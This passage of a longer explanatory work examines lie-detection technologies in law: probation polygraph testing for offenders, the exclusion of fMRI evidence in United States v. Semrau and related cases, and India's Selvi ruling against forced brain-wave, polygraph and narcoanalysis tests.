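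The tested offenders had a two- to three-hour interview with a trained examiner as well as the polygraph, while the comparison group had only routine supervision, so comparing the two groups cannot show whether the polygraph itself is needed. A long, well-prepared interview might have produced many of the same disclosures by itself. Testing this would require a third group who had the interview but no polygraph.

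If the interview alone gets offenders to disclose, the probation service could drop the polygraph and avoid its errors. But if they disclose because they believe in the machine, the benefit may not last. Among 66 offenders who took three tests, average disclosures in the session fell from 0.98 to 0.77 and then 0.47. The decline narrowly missed statistical significance, and it could mean that the men were behaving better, that they had less left to tell, or that some had lied, passed and stopped worrying. Offenders on licence can be tested for years, so they have more chances than job applicants to learn that they can lie and pass.

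Officials also have a reason to overstate what the test can do, because its usefulness depends on offenders believing in it. HMPPS's rules define a failed test as one in which the data indicate that the person "has not been telling the truth". A leaflet that gave offenders a realistic error rate would be more honest, but it might produce fewer disclosures.

### False admissions and misplaced reassurance

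An offender who has just heard that he failed may make something up to explain the result. Jeffrey Deskovic confessed falsely after his interrogators told him he had failed a test. A released offender has a strong reason not to invent a serious breach, since it could send him back to prison, but he might invent a minor one to end the conversation. This risk is probably limited, because only about a fifth of the disclosures in the pilot's polygraph sessions came after the test. But someone who expects the machine to pick up his nervousness may also make a false admission before the test. The pilot cannot show how often either happens.

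Passed tests may be the greater danger to the public. Under HMPPS's rules, a series of passes can contribute to a lower risk rating, alongside other evidence, and may lead officers to suspend testing. But the results of one person's tests are not independent. A man who is calm when he lies, or who has learned an effective countermeasure, will probably pass again, as Aldrich Ames did. Three passes are therefore much weaker evidence of honesty than they would be if the tests were independent. In that case, if each test missed 12 percent of liars, a liar would pass three in a row only about once in 580 attempts.

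The domestic abuse pilot could provide better evidence. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Justice* records a minister's answer that the pilot would be a randomised trial with independent evaluators, who would report to Parliament before any national roll-out. The law firm Kingsley Napley calculated from official estimates that the pilot would cost about £5,000 for each of some 300 offenders, and doubted that it would have much effect. The evaluations were still unfinished in June 2025, almost four years after the pilot began. Random assignment would remove the doubts about whether the groups were comparable, but a trial that compares polygraph tests with ordinary supervision cannot separate the effect of the machine from the effect of the interview.

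### American supervision and the right to silence

American probation officers and treatment programmes use the polygraph far more widely. A 2010 survey that Gannon and colleagues cite found that just under 80 percent of community treatment programmes for adult male sex offenders used it. Many programmes also use it to check an offender's account of his entire sexual history, including unprosecuted crimes. This raises a problem under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves.

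*McKune v. Lile* (2002) concerned Robert Lile, a Kansas prisoner who refused to join a treatment programme that required him to admit his crime, write out his sexual history and take a polygraph test on it. The state did not promise to keep his answers out of court. Because he refused, he would be moved to a maximum-security unit and lose privileges such as some visits and prison earnings. The US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that these penalties did not amount to unconstitutional compulsion. Justice O'Connor cast the deciding vote because she thought they were not severe enough.

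A federal appeals court reached the opposite result in *United States v. Antelope* (2005), where the penalty was prison. Lawrence Antelope had pleaded guilty to possessing child pornography, and his supervision required a similar sexual history with polygraph tests. He refused to take part without immunity from prosecution, and the trial court twice sent him to prison. The appeals court ruled that this violated his rights. He faced a real danger of prosecution because his counsellor had said he would report admissions of past crimes to the authorities.

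Paul could also go to prison for refusing a test, but section 30 gives him a protection that neither Lile nor Antelope had. That protection is narrower than the immunity American law requires before the government can force someone to give incriminating answers, because the American immunity also covers evidence that investigators find by following up those answers. English police may follow up what Paul says in a polygraph session, and prosecutors may charge him based on what the police find.

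## United States v. Semrau and brain-scan lie detection

A polygraph measures bodily arousal, which truthful people feel too. In the early 2000s, researchers hoped to avoid this problem by looking for signs of lying in the brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. By 2006, two American companies were selling the scans. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist facing trial for fraud in Tennessee, wanted a jury to hear that his scans showed he was honest. A federal court excluded the evidence in 2010, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2012, largely because nobody knew how often such scans were wrong outside a laboratory.

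### From blood flow to a verdict

When nerve cells in one part of the brain become more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows to them. Blood carrying oxygen behaves differently in a magnetic field from blood without it. The scanner measures this difference, called the blood-oxygen-level dependent (BOLD) signal, in many thousands of voxels, which are cubes of brain tissue about three millimetres wide. The whole brain is always active, so the signal during a single task means little. Researchers therefore subtract the signal during one task from the signal during another.

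For lie detection, the two tasks are lying and telling the truth. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection*, a 2024 review, gives the usual rationale that a liar has to suppress the truth, which is the natural answer, and that this conflict should show up in the brain. William Marston had a similar idea in 1922, when he measured James Frye's blood pressure.

Most early brain-scan studies of lying reported only group averages, which cannot show whether a particular person is lying. If twelve people show more activity in some brain region, on average, when they lie, the pattern may hold for all of them or only for a few. The US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010) in the Semrau case cites a review that made this point. Of thirteen studies published between 2001 and 2008, only three tried to distinguish lies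 from truth in individuals, and none had more than 31 participants.

Cephos, one of the two companies, did have a method for individuals. Its founder, Steven Laken, had worked on it with the psychiatrist Andrew Kozel and others. It has three steps:

1. Scan a group of people while they lie and tell the truth, and find the regions that are more active when they lie. The team settled on three regions, all on the right side and towards the front of the brain: the orbitofrontal and inferior frontal area, the middle frontal area and the anterior cingulate.
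2. Scan a new person, and count the voxels in those regions that are clearly more active during each set of answers than during neutral questions.
3. Label the set of answers with the higher count as the lie.

Other researchers found that different regions predicted lying better, so even the choice of where to look was unsettled.

### The mock thefts

*Replication of Functional MRI Detection of Deception* (Kozel, Laken and colleagues, 2009) describes the experiment behind most of the company's claims. Each volunteer "stole" either a ring or a watch from a drawer and hid it in a locker. In the scanner, the volunteer spent 16 minutes answering questions about the ring, the watch, neutral facts and minor misdeeds, and denied taking either object, so one denial was true and the other was a lie. The researchers offered an extra $50 to anyone who fooled the investigator, but they paid it to everyone.

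| People tested | Lie correctly identified |
|---|---|
| 30 people in Charleston, whose scans the team used to build the method | 93% |
| 31 new people in Charleston | 90% |
| 29 people in Dallas, on a different scanner | 86% |
| Participants in a mock-sabotage study, given a shortened version | 71% |

Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. With only 29 people in the Dallas group, the true accuracy there could plausibly have been from 68 to 96 percent. Laken later told the court that studies had found accuracy between 86 and 97 percent, according to Stranch, though the lower court's report gives the upper figure as 93 percent. He and his co-authors also had a financial interest in the method. Cephos had licensed the patent applications, Laken held stock in the company, and Kozel was one of the inventors.

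The larger difficulty is that everyone in these experiments lied about one of the two objects, and the researchers knew it, so the scan only had to pick out which denial was the lie. Because nobody told the truth throughout, the experiments could not measure the false positive rate, or how often the scan would label a truthful person a liar. An innocent suspect would care most about that figure.

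The mock-sabotage study, also published in 2009, did include truthful people. The researchers scanned 57 volunteers, some of whom had committed a staged act of sabotage, and all of them denied it. The scan caught every guilty volunteer but cleared only 33 percent of the innocent ones. At those rates, if one of ten suspects was guilty, that person would fail the test, but so would about six of the nine innocent ones.

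The 71 percent figure that came up in court was the accuracy of the ring-or-watch test, not the sabotage test. The same volunteers took the ring-or-watch test afterwards as a check on the method. Kozel and colleagues suggested that fatigue, fewer questions and the lack of a cash incentive had lowered accuracy on that test. They may be right, but a method whose accuracy falls 15 to 20 percentage points when researchers drop some filler questions and the $50 prize is a fragile basis for evidence in a criminal trial.

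None of these volunteers had learned how to beat the scanner. In 2011 Giorgio Ganis and colleagues tested people who had. Their scan detected deception in every volunteer who cooperated, but in only about a third of those who made finger and toe movements too small to see. The movements raise brain activity during the comparison items, which shrinks or removes the difference the examiner looks for.

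### Lying, remembering and being selfish

Even an accurate scan might detect something that merely accompanies lying. A volunteer who has stolen a ring remembers the ring and pays more attention when it appears on the screen. Hakun and colleagues had three people choose a number and then scanned them while they looked at a series of numbers. In all three, the chosen number drew more activity in the frontal and parietal areas usually linked to deception, even when they looked at it without answering.

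Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) examined the problem more thoroughly in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*. In their experiment, 33 people played a game for money without being told to lie. Each player saw two ways of dividing a sum, for example $10 for the player and $7 for a partner or the reverse, and sent the partner a message recommending one. The partner could not see the amounts. In one version of the game, the message was a factual claim such as "Option A will earn you more money than B," which could be a lie. In the other, it was "I prefer that you choose option A," which could be selfish but not false.

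The researchers trained software on scans from the first version. Given two averaged images of a new person's brain, one from truthful messages and one from lies, the software told them apart 78.8 percent of the time. They then ran it on scans from the second version, in which nobody could lie, and it separated selfish choices from generous ones 69.7 percent of the time. The difference between the two results was not statistically significant. Much of the apparent signal of lying evidently came from acting in one's own interest, or from something else the two versions shared.

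Lee and colleagues then adjusted the software so that it could no longer predict selfishness. It could still detect lies to some extent, notably in the superior frontal gyrus, a strip along the top of the frontal lobe, so the brain may well contain information specific to deception. But the signal was very weak, with an accuracy index of 0.56 on single messages, where 0.5 is chance. The index was only 0.53 when the software had to distinguish lies from choices that were merely selfish.

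Other recent work also suggests that the brain regions usually linked to lying have several functions. *To lie or to tell the truth?*, a 2024 fMRI study, found that two of them, the left anterior cingulate and the anterior insula, were already active while people took in an opponent's response and prepared their next choice. The researchers thought this activity might reflect people monitoring their own performance, weighing rewards or ruling out alternatives. A truthful defendant trying hard to answer well would also do some of these things.

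### Semrau's bills

Semrau owned two companies that sent psychiatrists to nursing homes in Tennessee and Mississippi and billed Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes. The psychiatrists recorded each visit and its billing code on a log sheet. One of them, Roy Barnes, testified that he usually spent six to eight minutes with a patient and marked the code for managing medication.

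On 1 July 2003 Medicare cut its payment for that code in Mississippi from $37 to $23. Twenty days later, one of Semrau's companies began billing there under a different code, which paid $45 and was for visits that typically took 25 minutes. In August Semrau told his staff to bill every medication visit under the new code, whatever the psychiatrist had marked. Barnes said he had not known what the new code was. The practice stopped four days after a grand jury demanded records in December 2004.

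Prosecutors charged Semrau with 60 counts of health care fraud and 12 of money laundering, alleging about $3 million in fraudulent bills. Some charges concerned tests for involuntary movements, which his companies billed separately. According to the indictment, these tests belonged in the ordinary monthly visit. Semrau said that the codes were confusing and that he had followed advice from an insurer's telephone helpline. The prosecution had to prove that he intended to defraud the programmes, so the trial depended on what he had believed when he sent the bills.

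### Three scans

Semrau's lawyer approached Laken in late 2009. Cephos did the work for free, and nobody told the prosecution. Laken acknowledged that he and his company could profit if courts began to accept brain-scan lie detection as evidence.

Laken scanned Semrau on 30 December, starting at around six in the morning. Some questions were neutral, such as "Do you like to swim?", and others concerned the charges, such as "Did you bill CPT Code 99312 to cheat or defraud Medicare?" For each question about the charges, the screen told Semrau either to lie or to tell the truth. An innocent man who follows the instructions denies the fraud when told to be truthful and admits it when told to lie, so his "lie" answers should produce more brain activity. A guilty man who gives the same answers is lying when he denies the fraud, so the pattern should reverse. Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection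 Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability*, written by a fellow at a research centre that had helped the prosecutor prepare, explains the comparison this way.

| Scan | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2009 | The billing codes | Not deceptive |
| 30 December 2009, after a short break | The movement tests | Deceptive |
| 12 January 2010, about 7 p.m. | The movement tests, with shorter questions | Not deceptive |

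Laken blamed the second result on fatigue. Semrau had said he was very tired and had trouble reading the questions, so the explanation is plausible. But Semrau had also mentioned some fatigue after the first scan, and Laken conceded under cross-examination that the first result might be inaccurate for the same reason. Researchers had not retested anyone who failed in any of the studies Laken cited. Magistrate Judge Tu Pham, who heard the evidence, wondered whether a fourth scan would have come out deceptive again.

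Semrau was 63, and the research had covered only healthy people aged 18 to 50. Laken had assumed that age made no difference because he had seen no age effect within that range, but he agreed that nobody knew how the method worked on a man of 63.

The prosecutor then read questions from the scans and asked whether Semrau had answered each one truthfully. Laken said he did not know. He could say only that Semrau had been truthful "overall," and could not rule out that some answers were lies or say how many lies a person could tell and still pass. He described a man who was scanned on 20 questions that his partner had written. The result was deceptive, and when she confronted him, the man admitted lying on one question. Laken was unsure what this proved, and a confession after a failed test has the same weakness as evidence here as it does in polygraph research.

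The scan also showed, at most, whether Semrau believed his answers in the winter of 2009. The alleged fraud took place six to eight years earlier, and Laken knew of no research on how a lie looks in the brain after someone has maintained it for years.

### The "6 percent" and "100 percent" claims

Laken explained away the failed scan in his report by writing that a deceptive result for someone who claims to be telling the truth "is accurate only 6% of the time." The figure came from the mock-sabotage study and apparently meant that only 6 percent of the truthful volunteers would have passed if the cut-off had been set at Semrau's score.

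Peter Imrey, a statistician who testified for the prosecution, called Laken's conclusion "mathematically, statistically and scientifically incorrect." Laken had confused the chance that a truthful person passes with the chance that a person who fails is lying. Suppose that half of the people tested are lying, that every liar fails, and that 94 percent of truthful people also fail. Then about 52 percent of those who fail are liars, so a failed scan is almost no evidence either way and does not make Semrau 94 percent likely to be honest. Laken's figure would be right only if about 6 percent of the people tested were lying, and even then the scan would have added almost nothing.

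Laken's report described the passed third scan as "100% accurate in determining truthfulness from a truthful person." The reasoning behind this claim is better than its wording. No guilty volunteer passed in the sabotage study, and if liars never pass, then anyone who passes is telling the truth, no matter how many honest people fail. Such a test would be valuable to a defendant who passed it, but useless to a prosecutor because honest people could fail it too.

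The value of Semrau's scans as evidence then depends on whether liars like him ever pass. Imrey said that Laken's error rates rested on "almost no data" and did not apply to the real world or to Semrau's scans. A small study cannot rule out a substantial rate of misses, because a test that misses one liar in four still has about a 1 in 18 chance of catching ten in a row. The ring-or-watch scans in the same study compared two sets of answers to see which produced more activity, much as Semrau's did, and the result was wrong 29 percent of the time.

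### The rulings of 2010 and 2012

After a two-day hearing in May 2010, Pham recommended that the court exclude the evidence on two grounds. The first was the Daubert standard of reliability under Rule 702. He accepted that Laken was qualified, that researchers could test the method, and that journals had published studies of it. But the method had no known error rate outside the laboratory and no agreed standards for its use, and scientists had not generally accepted it. Pham quoted a 2008 article that called fMRI "currently not ready to be used in real-world lie detection." Two of its three authors, including Kozel, were scientific advisers to Cephos.

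The second ground was Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. Laken testified that nobody would have released unfavourable results, so Semrau had risked nothing. Pham also did not see how an opinion that Semrau was truthful overall could help a jury that had to decide on particular bills. As with a privately commissioned polygraph test, the jury would hear only about a pass, and the public would be harmed by any errors. The person in the scanner is better protected, because examiners need them to keep still and answer on cue, and so can hardly scan someone who refuses. Kozel and colleagues, for example, checked for head movements of more than three millimetres.

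Shen and Jones report in *Brain Scans as Evidence* that the district court adopted the recommendation on 10 June 2010. The ruling did not bind other courts, but it attracted national attention. The court dismissed two counts before the verdict. The jury convicted Semrau on three counts of fraud, all involving visits by Barnes, and acquitted him on the rest. The court sentenced him to 18 months and ordered him to repay $245,435.

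The verdict was almost the opposite of the first day's scan results. Semrau had passed the scan about billing codes, where the jury found some fraud, and failed the one about movement tests, where it found none. That does not prove the scans wrong, because an acquittal means only that jurors had a reasonable doubt, and the jury may have made mistakes. The appeals court thought a general finding of honesty was consistent with guilt on a small part of the charges, which was another reason to consider the finding unhelpful.

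The appeals court upheld the exclusion in September 2012 and called its decision the first by any American jurisdiction on fMRI lie detection in a criminal case. Judge Stranch agreed with Pham on both rules. She was particularly troubled by the third scan. If most truthful people fail, as Laken said, an examiner can always justify retesting until the person passes.

Neither judge ruled out brain scans permanently. Stranch quoted Laken's remark, "I would subject myself to this over a jury any day," and wrote that a trial judge might someday agree with him. *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012), a Stanford Law School post, called the decision right, "at least based on what we know now."

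### Whether anyone could supply a real-world error rate

Stranch questioned whether researchers could test the scans on real lies at all. Only Semrau knew if he was lying, so nobody could check any of his three results. Laken had made the same point when he asked how anyone would establish the truth in a real case. If the truth can rarely be established in real cases, strictly requiring an error rate from them would permanently exclude every lie detector.

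Pham saw this problem and did not apply the error-rate factor strictly. In a footnote, he wrote that courts might one day admit fMRI evidence even if nobody could measure its error rate in real life, because the error rate is only one factor. He cited a case in which an appeals court had accepted fingerprint analysis without a known real-world error rate. He added that although researchers cannot threaten volunteers with prison, they could address most of the other gaps. They could scan older people and people on medication, test lies that are months or years old, let people decide for themselves whether to lie, and retest people who have failed.

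Researchers can sometimes find out who lied even when the stakes are real. In the Oklahoma jail study of voice analysers, urine samples showed which arrested men had lied about taking drugs. Researchers could run the same study with a brain scanner. It would be slow and expensive, but it would give an error rate for denials that physical evidence can check.

Laboratory studies cannot establish how accurate a brain scan would be for Semrau's denials, because whether he meant to cheat Medicare depends on his past state of mind, which researchers cannot check. A court that relied on a scan would have to assume that accuracy carries over from lies that researchers can check to lies that they cannot. That would be a fair assumption if accuracy stayed about the same across different people, questions and stakes, but so far it has not. It ranged from 71 to 93 percent in versions of a single task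 with healthy volunteers, and an early experiment found that memorised lies produced less activity than improvised ones in nearly all the regions linked to deception. Lie detectors are most attractive when no other evidence can settle the matter, which is also when researchers cannot check the results.

The strongest argument for the defence comes from the law professor Frederick Schauer. He argues that scientists who lack a good method can leave a question open, but a jury has to reach a verdict, and excluding flawed science leaves it relying on its own impression of the witness, which is even more flawed. Jurors detect lies only a little better than chance, so the argument has force, especially when a defendant needs only a reasonable doubt. But it holds only if the scan is more accurate than jurors' impressions for a person like the defendant, and in 2010 there was no evidence on whether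 it was for a 63-year-old who had taken three scans.

### Wilson v. Corestaff and Maryland v. Smith

On the second day of Semrau's hearing, a state court in Brooklyn rejected another of Laken's scans. Cynette Wilson, a temporary worker at an investment bank, had complained after a bank employee faxed a nude photograph to her workstation. She said her agency, Corestaff, then stopped giving her good assignments. Another Corestaff worker, Ronald Armstrong, said a supervisor had told him not to place her because of the complaint, but the supervisor denied it. According to Stanford Law School, Wilson's lawyer hoped scanning Armstrong would break the stalemate.

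In *Wilson v Corestaff Servs. L.P.* (2010), Judge Miller refused to hold a hearing on the science. New York follows the Frye test, and its courts also require expert testimony to cover something that ordinary jurors cannot judge themselves. Miller held that jurors can judge a witness's credibility, so he excluded the scan without needing to decide whether the method was generally accepted. He added that a cursory look at the literature showed that scientists had not accepted it.

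Maryland also used the Frye test when Gary Smith, facing a second trial for murder, offered scans by the other company, No Lie MRI, to support his account. Judge Eric Johnson excluded them in August 2012, a month before the Semrau appeal was decided. *fMRI and Lie Detection*, from the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, quotes his finding that the technique "has not achieved general acceptance in the scientific community."

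Better studies could meet Johnson's objection and most of Pham's, but not Miller's main one, which would keep out even a perfect scan.

### Cephos and No Lie MRI

Neither company persuaded a court to admit its scans in any of these cases. Laken knew of only one earlier case in which a court had heard such testimony, a challenge to a conviction in South Carolina, and it is unclear what use the judge made of it.

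The companies had hoped for a much wider market. No Lie MRI, whose method came from psychiatrist Daniel Langleben's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, advertised its scans for fighting insurance fraud, building trust in political leaders and "risk reduction in dating." Hiring was less promising because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which is not limited to polygraphs, probably bars most private employers from asking for a scan.

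The companies' basic problem was a lack of evidence. Langleben and Moriarty (2012) wrote that the accuracy and specificity of the scans were still in question, and that attempts to use them in court had not produced the data needed to settle the matter. A company could test a defendant for free in the hope of a favourable ruling, but a large trial that included older people, long-standing lies and deliberate attempts to defeat the test would have cost far more and might have ended the business.

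*Integrating Brain Science and Law*, published in 2017, still cited both companies as firms that claimed to offer reliable scans despite the unresolved problems. There is little public record of what either did after that. University researchers have continued the work, but in their 2024 experiments Lee and colleagues were still trying to establish what the scans measure, which the companies needed to know before selling them.

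## India's brain-wave tests and the Selvi judgment

In May 2010, three judges of the Supreme Court of India held in *Smt. Selvi & Ors. v. State of Karnataka* (*Selvi*) that forcing people to take lie-detector, brain-wave or truth-drug tests makes them testify against themselves. Better research could not remove that objection, whereas American courts kept Lorne Semrau's brain scans from the jury largely because nobody knew how often such scans were wrong. Before the *Selvi* ruling, Indian police had used brain-wave tests in hundreds of investigations, and a court in Pune had relied on one when it convicted a young woman of murder.

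### The P300 and "brain fingerprinting"

Brain-wave tests use an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity made through electrodes on the scalp. In 1965 Samuel Sutton discovered a spike, called the P300, that appears about 300 milliseconds after a person notices something unexpected or meaningful, such as a "boop" after a string of "beeps." Researchers needed computers to pick out the spike because it overlaps with unrelated brain activity in the EEG.

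The P300 can replace sweating as the signal in a concealed information test, which looks for signs that a person recognises details of a crime. With either signal, the test's main weakness is that innocent people may know the details too. The *Selvi* judges gave the example of a bystander who had watched a murder or robbery.

The American neuroscientist Lawrence Farwell developed a version called brain fingerprinting in the mid-1980s. He also measures a longer response, from 300 to 800 milliseconds after the item appears. He claims a 100 percent success rate in separating criminals from innocent people, according to ThePrint's *Police used brain forensics in 700 cases*, a reprint of Jonathan Moens's investigation for *Science* (2025). Farwell has published in established journals, but several experts told Moens there was little evidence that the method works. In 2001 the US Government Accountability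 Office reported that the CIA, the FBI and other agencies did not expect to use it, mainly because it had few applications. Farwell says the agencies never tried to evaluate its validity and that Pakistan's government later bought it.

### Harrington v. State

Supporters of brain fingerprinting often cite the case of Terry Harrington, whom an Iowa court convicted of murder in 1978, partly on the testimony of an accomplice. The police had offered the accomplice leniency and withheld reports about another possible suspect, but this emerged only many years later. Farwell tested Harrington and reported that he had no memory of details of the murder. Harrington asked for a new trial, citing the withheld reports, the main witness's retraction and the brain test.

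In 2003 the Iowa Supreme Court ruled for Harrington because the prosecution had withheld the reports. It gave the brain test "no further consideration" because it did not need the test to decide the appeal. The educational website Finding Dulcinea, however, wrote that Farwell had used brain scanning to help free a convicted murderer.

The test result was also hard to interpret. A missing response is evidence of innocence only if the real killer would have noticed the details and still remembered them two decades later, which is a large assumption.

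Jimmy Ray Slaughter, on death row in Oklahoma for two murders, offered a similar result from Farwell in 2005. The state's criminal appeals court rejected it, partly because Slaughter should have raised it earlier. The judges also found that Farwell had supported his claims about error rates and scientific acceptance only with his own affidavit, and that the evidence would probably fail the Daubert standard.

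### How the Indian test claims to detect lived experience

Champadi Raman Mukundan, an Indian clinical psychologist, worked with a government forensic laboratory in Gandhinagar to develop a test meant to tell whether a person had taken part in a crime or merely knew about it. His company, Axxonet, had a prototype of the test, called Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling (BEOS), by about 2005.

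The theory is that an experience leaves traces of its emotions and physical sensations in the brain, and that remembering it reactivates those traces. Mukundan called the resulting pattern "experiential knowledge," which someone who had only read about a stabbing should not show.

The examiner first interviews the police and the suspect, then breaks each account into short first-person phrases. The suspect listens to the phrases in silence while wearing an EEG headset. Software marks each phrase that seems to evoke experiential knowledge, and the examiner looks for a run of marked phrases at the important points in the story. Deepti Puranik, a forensic scientist who says she has given 200 to 300 of these tests, told Moens that a response to "I took a knife" proves nothing alone, but that a further response to "I held it to his neck" would make participation more likely.

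### The published evidence

Axxonet most often cites a study of 110 people that the Gandhinagar laboratory carried out between 2006 and 2008, after police had used BEOS in hundreds of real cases. About half of the volunteers broke into a room and stole from a piggy bank, while the others only heard the facts of the theft. BEOS identified about 90 percent of the thieves and wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the rest. The study has not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

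The design is sensible, because the comparison group knew about the crime without having committed it. But a 5 percent false positive rate among some 55 people is about three people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 15 percent. Sridhar Devarajan, a neuroscientist in Bengaluru, told Moens that such research should include tens of thousands of people. A few hundred would be enough to measure the error rate in a mock theft. The bigger problem, which more volunteers would not solve, is that innocent suspects have usually spent days or weeks hearing, imagining and denying the police version of events. Anthony Wagner, who directs a memory laboratory at Stanford University, suggested that BEOS might pick up a memory formed during the suspect's interview.

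This possibility would make a positive result much weaker evidence of guilt. If police test ten suspects and one is guilty, about two in three positive results would be correct at the study's error rates. If interrogation raised the false positive rate to 30 percent, only one in four would be.

In 2008 a group of leading neuroscientists reviewed the research for the Indian government and visited laboratories that used the test. They found no peer-reviewed research supporting the idea of experiential knowledge. They also found that irrelevant phrases were as likely to produce the telltale signal as relevant ones, which would make the signal worthless. They called the scientific basis "suboptimal" and recommended that courts not use the results as evidence. Four months later the government's forensic directorate disbanded the committee, saying that not all its members had visited the laboratories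 and that the laboratories were "doing good work."

Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because the method is a trade secret. Emily Murphy, an American legal scholar who met Mukundan in 2009, said he would not show her how the method worked. Meghana Srivatsav, who worked at the laboratory and then at Axxonet, recalled that the company constantly adjusted the system while police were using it. Chetan Mukundan, the inventor's son and a director of Axxonet, said that qualified experts had validated BEOS and that a foreign police agency had obtained excellent results in an independent trial, but the agency's report is confidential.

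### The trial of Aditi Sharma

Aditi Sharma had been engaged to Udit Bharati but left him for Pravin Khandelwal. Bharati died of arsenic poisoning, and prosecutors accused Sharma of giving him poisoned *prasad*, a sweet that Hindus offer to a god and then share. They charged Khandelwal as her co-conspirator.

Sharma agreed to a BEOS test. According to a case brief by Wooster on *State of Maharashtra v. Sharma*, the examiner attached 32 electrodes to her head and played a recorded voice describing the alleged murder. The statements included "I bought arsenic" and, as a neutral comparison, "The sky is blue," according to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. When Sharma heard the incriminating statements, bright colours on the display indicated activity in areas that the examiner linked to memory. The examiner told the court that this showed she had experiential knowledge of the murder.

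On 12 June 2008 the judge, Shalini Phansalkar-Joshi, convicted both defendants and sentenced them to life in prison. There was other evidence, including the claim that Sharma had carried the poisoned sweet, but the judge gave the brain test great weight. MercatorNet's *Liar liar brain on fire* quotes the ruling that the operator's expertise "can in no way be challenged." J. Peter Rosenfeld, an American psychologist who studies brain-wave lie detection, had examined the developers' material for a reporter. He told ReachMD, a medical broadcaster, that no peer-reviewed evidence supported the method.

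The convictions soon looked weak for reasons unrelated to doubts about the test. *Update on Indian BEOS case* (Murphy, 2009) reported that the Bombay High Court had released both defendants on bail. The court found no real evidence that Khandelwal had joined a conspiracy. It also found the evidence that Sharma had possessed the poisoned sweet unconvincing, and could not rule out that someone had planted it. Neither bail order mentioned the brain test. Bail did not overturn the convictions, but it seems unlikely that the High Court would have ignored a test that could prove Sharma had committed the murder.

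### The challenge to three techniques

*Selvi* combined several appeals by people who objected to being tested without their consent. The government's laboratory manuals allowed examiners to test people on a court's order even if they refused. Examiners often combined the techniques, for example using a polygraph or brain-wave test to check what someone had said under the influence of a drug.

| Technique | Method | What the examiner hopes to learn | Problem the Court noted |
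|---|---|---|---|
| Narcoanalysis | Doctors inject sodium pentothal, an anaesthetic, in a dose that produces a trance, and a psychologist asks questions | Facts the person is hiding | Some people can still lie, and others become very suggestible |
| Polygraph | Sensors record bodily reactions to questions | Whether the answers are lies | Fear, anxiety and confusion cause the same reactions |
| Brain-wave test | Electrodes record responses to words, sounds or pictures | Whether the person recognises details of the crime | Recognition does not prove involvement |

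The government argued that the tests did no bodily harm, helped investigators prevent crimes, and gave them leads rather than trial evidence. It also presented the tests as a gentler alternative to the beatings that Indian police allegedly used widely. That argument has some force, since a suspect might well prefer a brain-wave test to a beating, but it holds only if police would otherwise beat suspects, which the law already forbids.

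### Why the results count as testimony

Article 20(3) of India's Constitution provides that no accused person "shall be compelled to be a witness against himself." The Supreme Court held in *State of Bombay v. Kathi Kalu Oghad* (1961) that being a witness means conveying personal knowledge of relevant facts. Police could therefore compel a suspect to give fingerprints or a handwriting sample, which investigators only compare with other evidence.

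One of the lower courts in *Selvi* had put polygraph and brain-wave tests in the same category as fingerprints, because the person tested does not have to give spoken answers. The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that the examiner uses the person's reactions to get information from the person's mind that investigators would not otherwise have. In the court's view, the result serves the same purpose as an answer, and the person loses the choice between speaking and staying silent.

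The lower court had also allowed drug-induced statements, reasoning that nobody knows beforehand whether they will be incriminating. But by the time anyone finds out, the suspect has already spoken. The Supreme Court extended the protection against self-incrimination to the investigation stage, so police could not avoid it by promising to keep the results out of court.

The judges also relied on Article 21, which protects personal liberty. Indian courts interpret it to include fair procedure, privacy and freedom from cruel or degrading treatment. They held that testing people without consent restrains their bodies and invades their mental privacy, and that allowing it could give the police disproportionate power. This protection extends beyond defendants, because the Court held that nobody should face a forced test in a criminal investigation "or otherwise." The laboratory manual had recommended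 polygraph tests for people who reported sexual offences, including children, and the ruling protects them too.

### Whether the reasoning would survive an accurate test

Unlike the Frye and Daubert standards, which exclude lie tests until researchers show that they work, *Selvi*'s rule against forced tests would apply even to an accurate test. Greater accuracy would strengthen the objection to forced testing. If a brain-wave test could show with certainty that a suspect had held a knife to a victim's throat, forcing the suspect to take it would extract the very fact that the right to silence lets the suspect withhold.

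The best counter-argument is that a brain response resembles a blood sample. The suspect asserts nothing, cannot give a false answer in the ordinary sense, and has no more control over a P300 than over a blood type. People's bodies also often reveal their thoughts, and a detective may tell a court that a suspect turned pale at the victim's name. If the right exists mainly to prevent torture and false confessions, a painless and accurate test does not conflict with its purpose.

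A fingerprint matches a mark whatever its owner knows or remembers, but a brain response is useful to the police only because it reveals a memory. The examiner also provokes the response by presenting a phrase that works as a question. Turning pale is different because the police do not compel it. In 1966 the US Supreme Court allowed a compelled blood test but remarked in the same ruling that lie-detector tests might be essentially testimonial.

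Whether forced tests are acceptable depends on what the right to silence is for. If it only guards against brutality and error, the tests should be acceptable once they are accurate and painless. The *Selvi* judges thought it also protects people from having to supply the case against themselves, which would rule out forced tests however well they work. Their view fits the text of Article 20(3), which makes no exception for truthful testimony.

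The Court's reason for excluding the results of voluntary tests is less convincing. It held that they cannot be evidence because the person "does not exercise conscious control over the responses." People do not control their DNA either, and courts admit DNA evidence. If a defendant wanted to use an accurate test to prove his innocence, his lack of conscious control would be a reason to trust the result. Unreliability is a better reason to exclude voluntary tests today, but that reason would no longer apply if the tests became reliable.

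### What consent allows, and how free it is

After a voluntary test, prosecutors may use information or objects that the police later discover with its help. If a suspect under sodium pentothal tells the examiner that the weapon is in a well, a court can hear about the weapon but cannot treat the test result itself as evidence. The Court made guidelines that India's National Human Rights Commission had published for polygraph tests in 2000 binding, and required similar safeguards for the other two techniques:

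- The suspect must have access to a lawyer, and the police and the lawyer must explain the physical, emotional and legal consequences.
- The suspect must give consent before a magistrate, who considers how long the police have held the suspect and how they conducted the interrogation.
- An independent body, such as a hospital, must record the test with a lawyer present.

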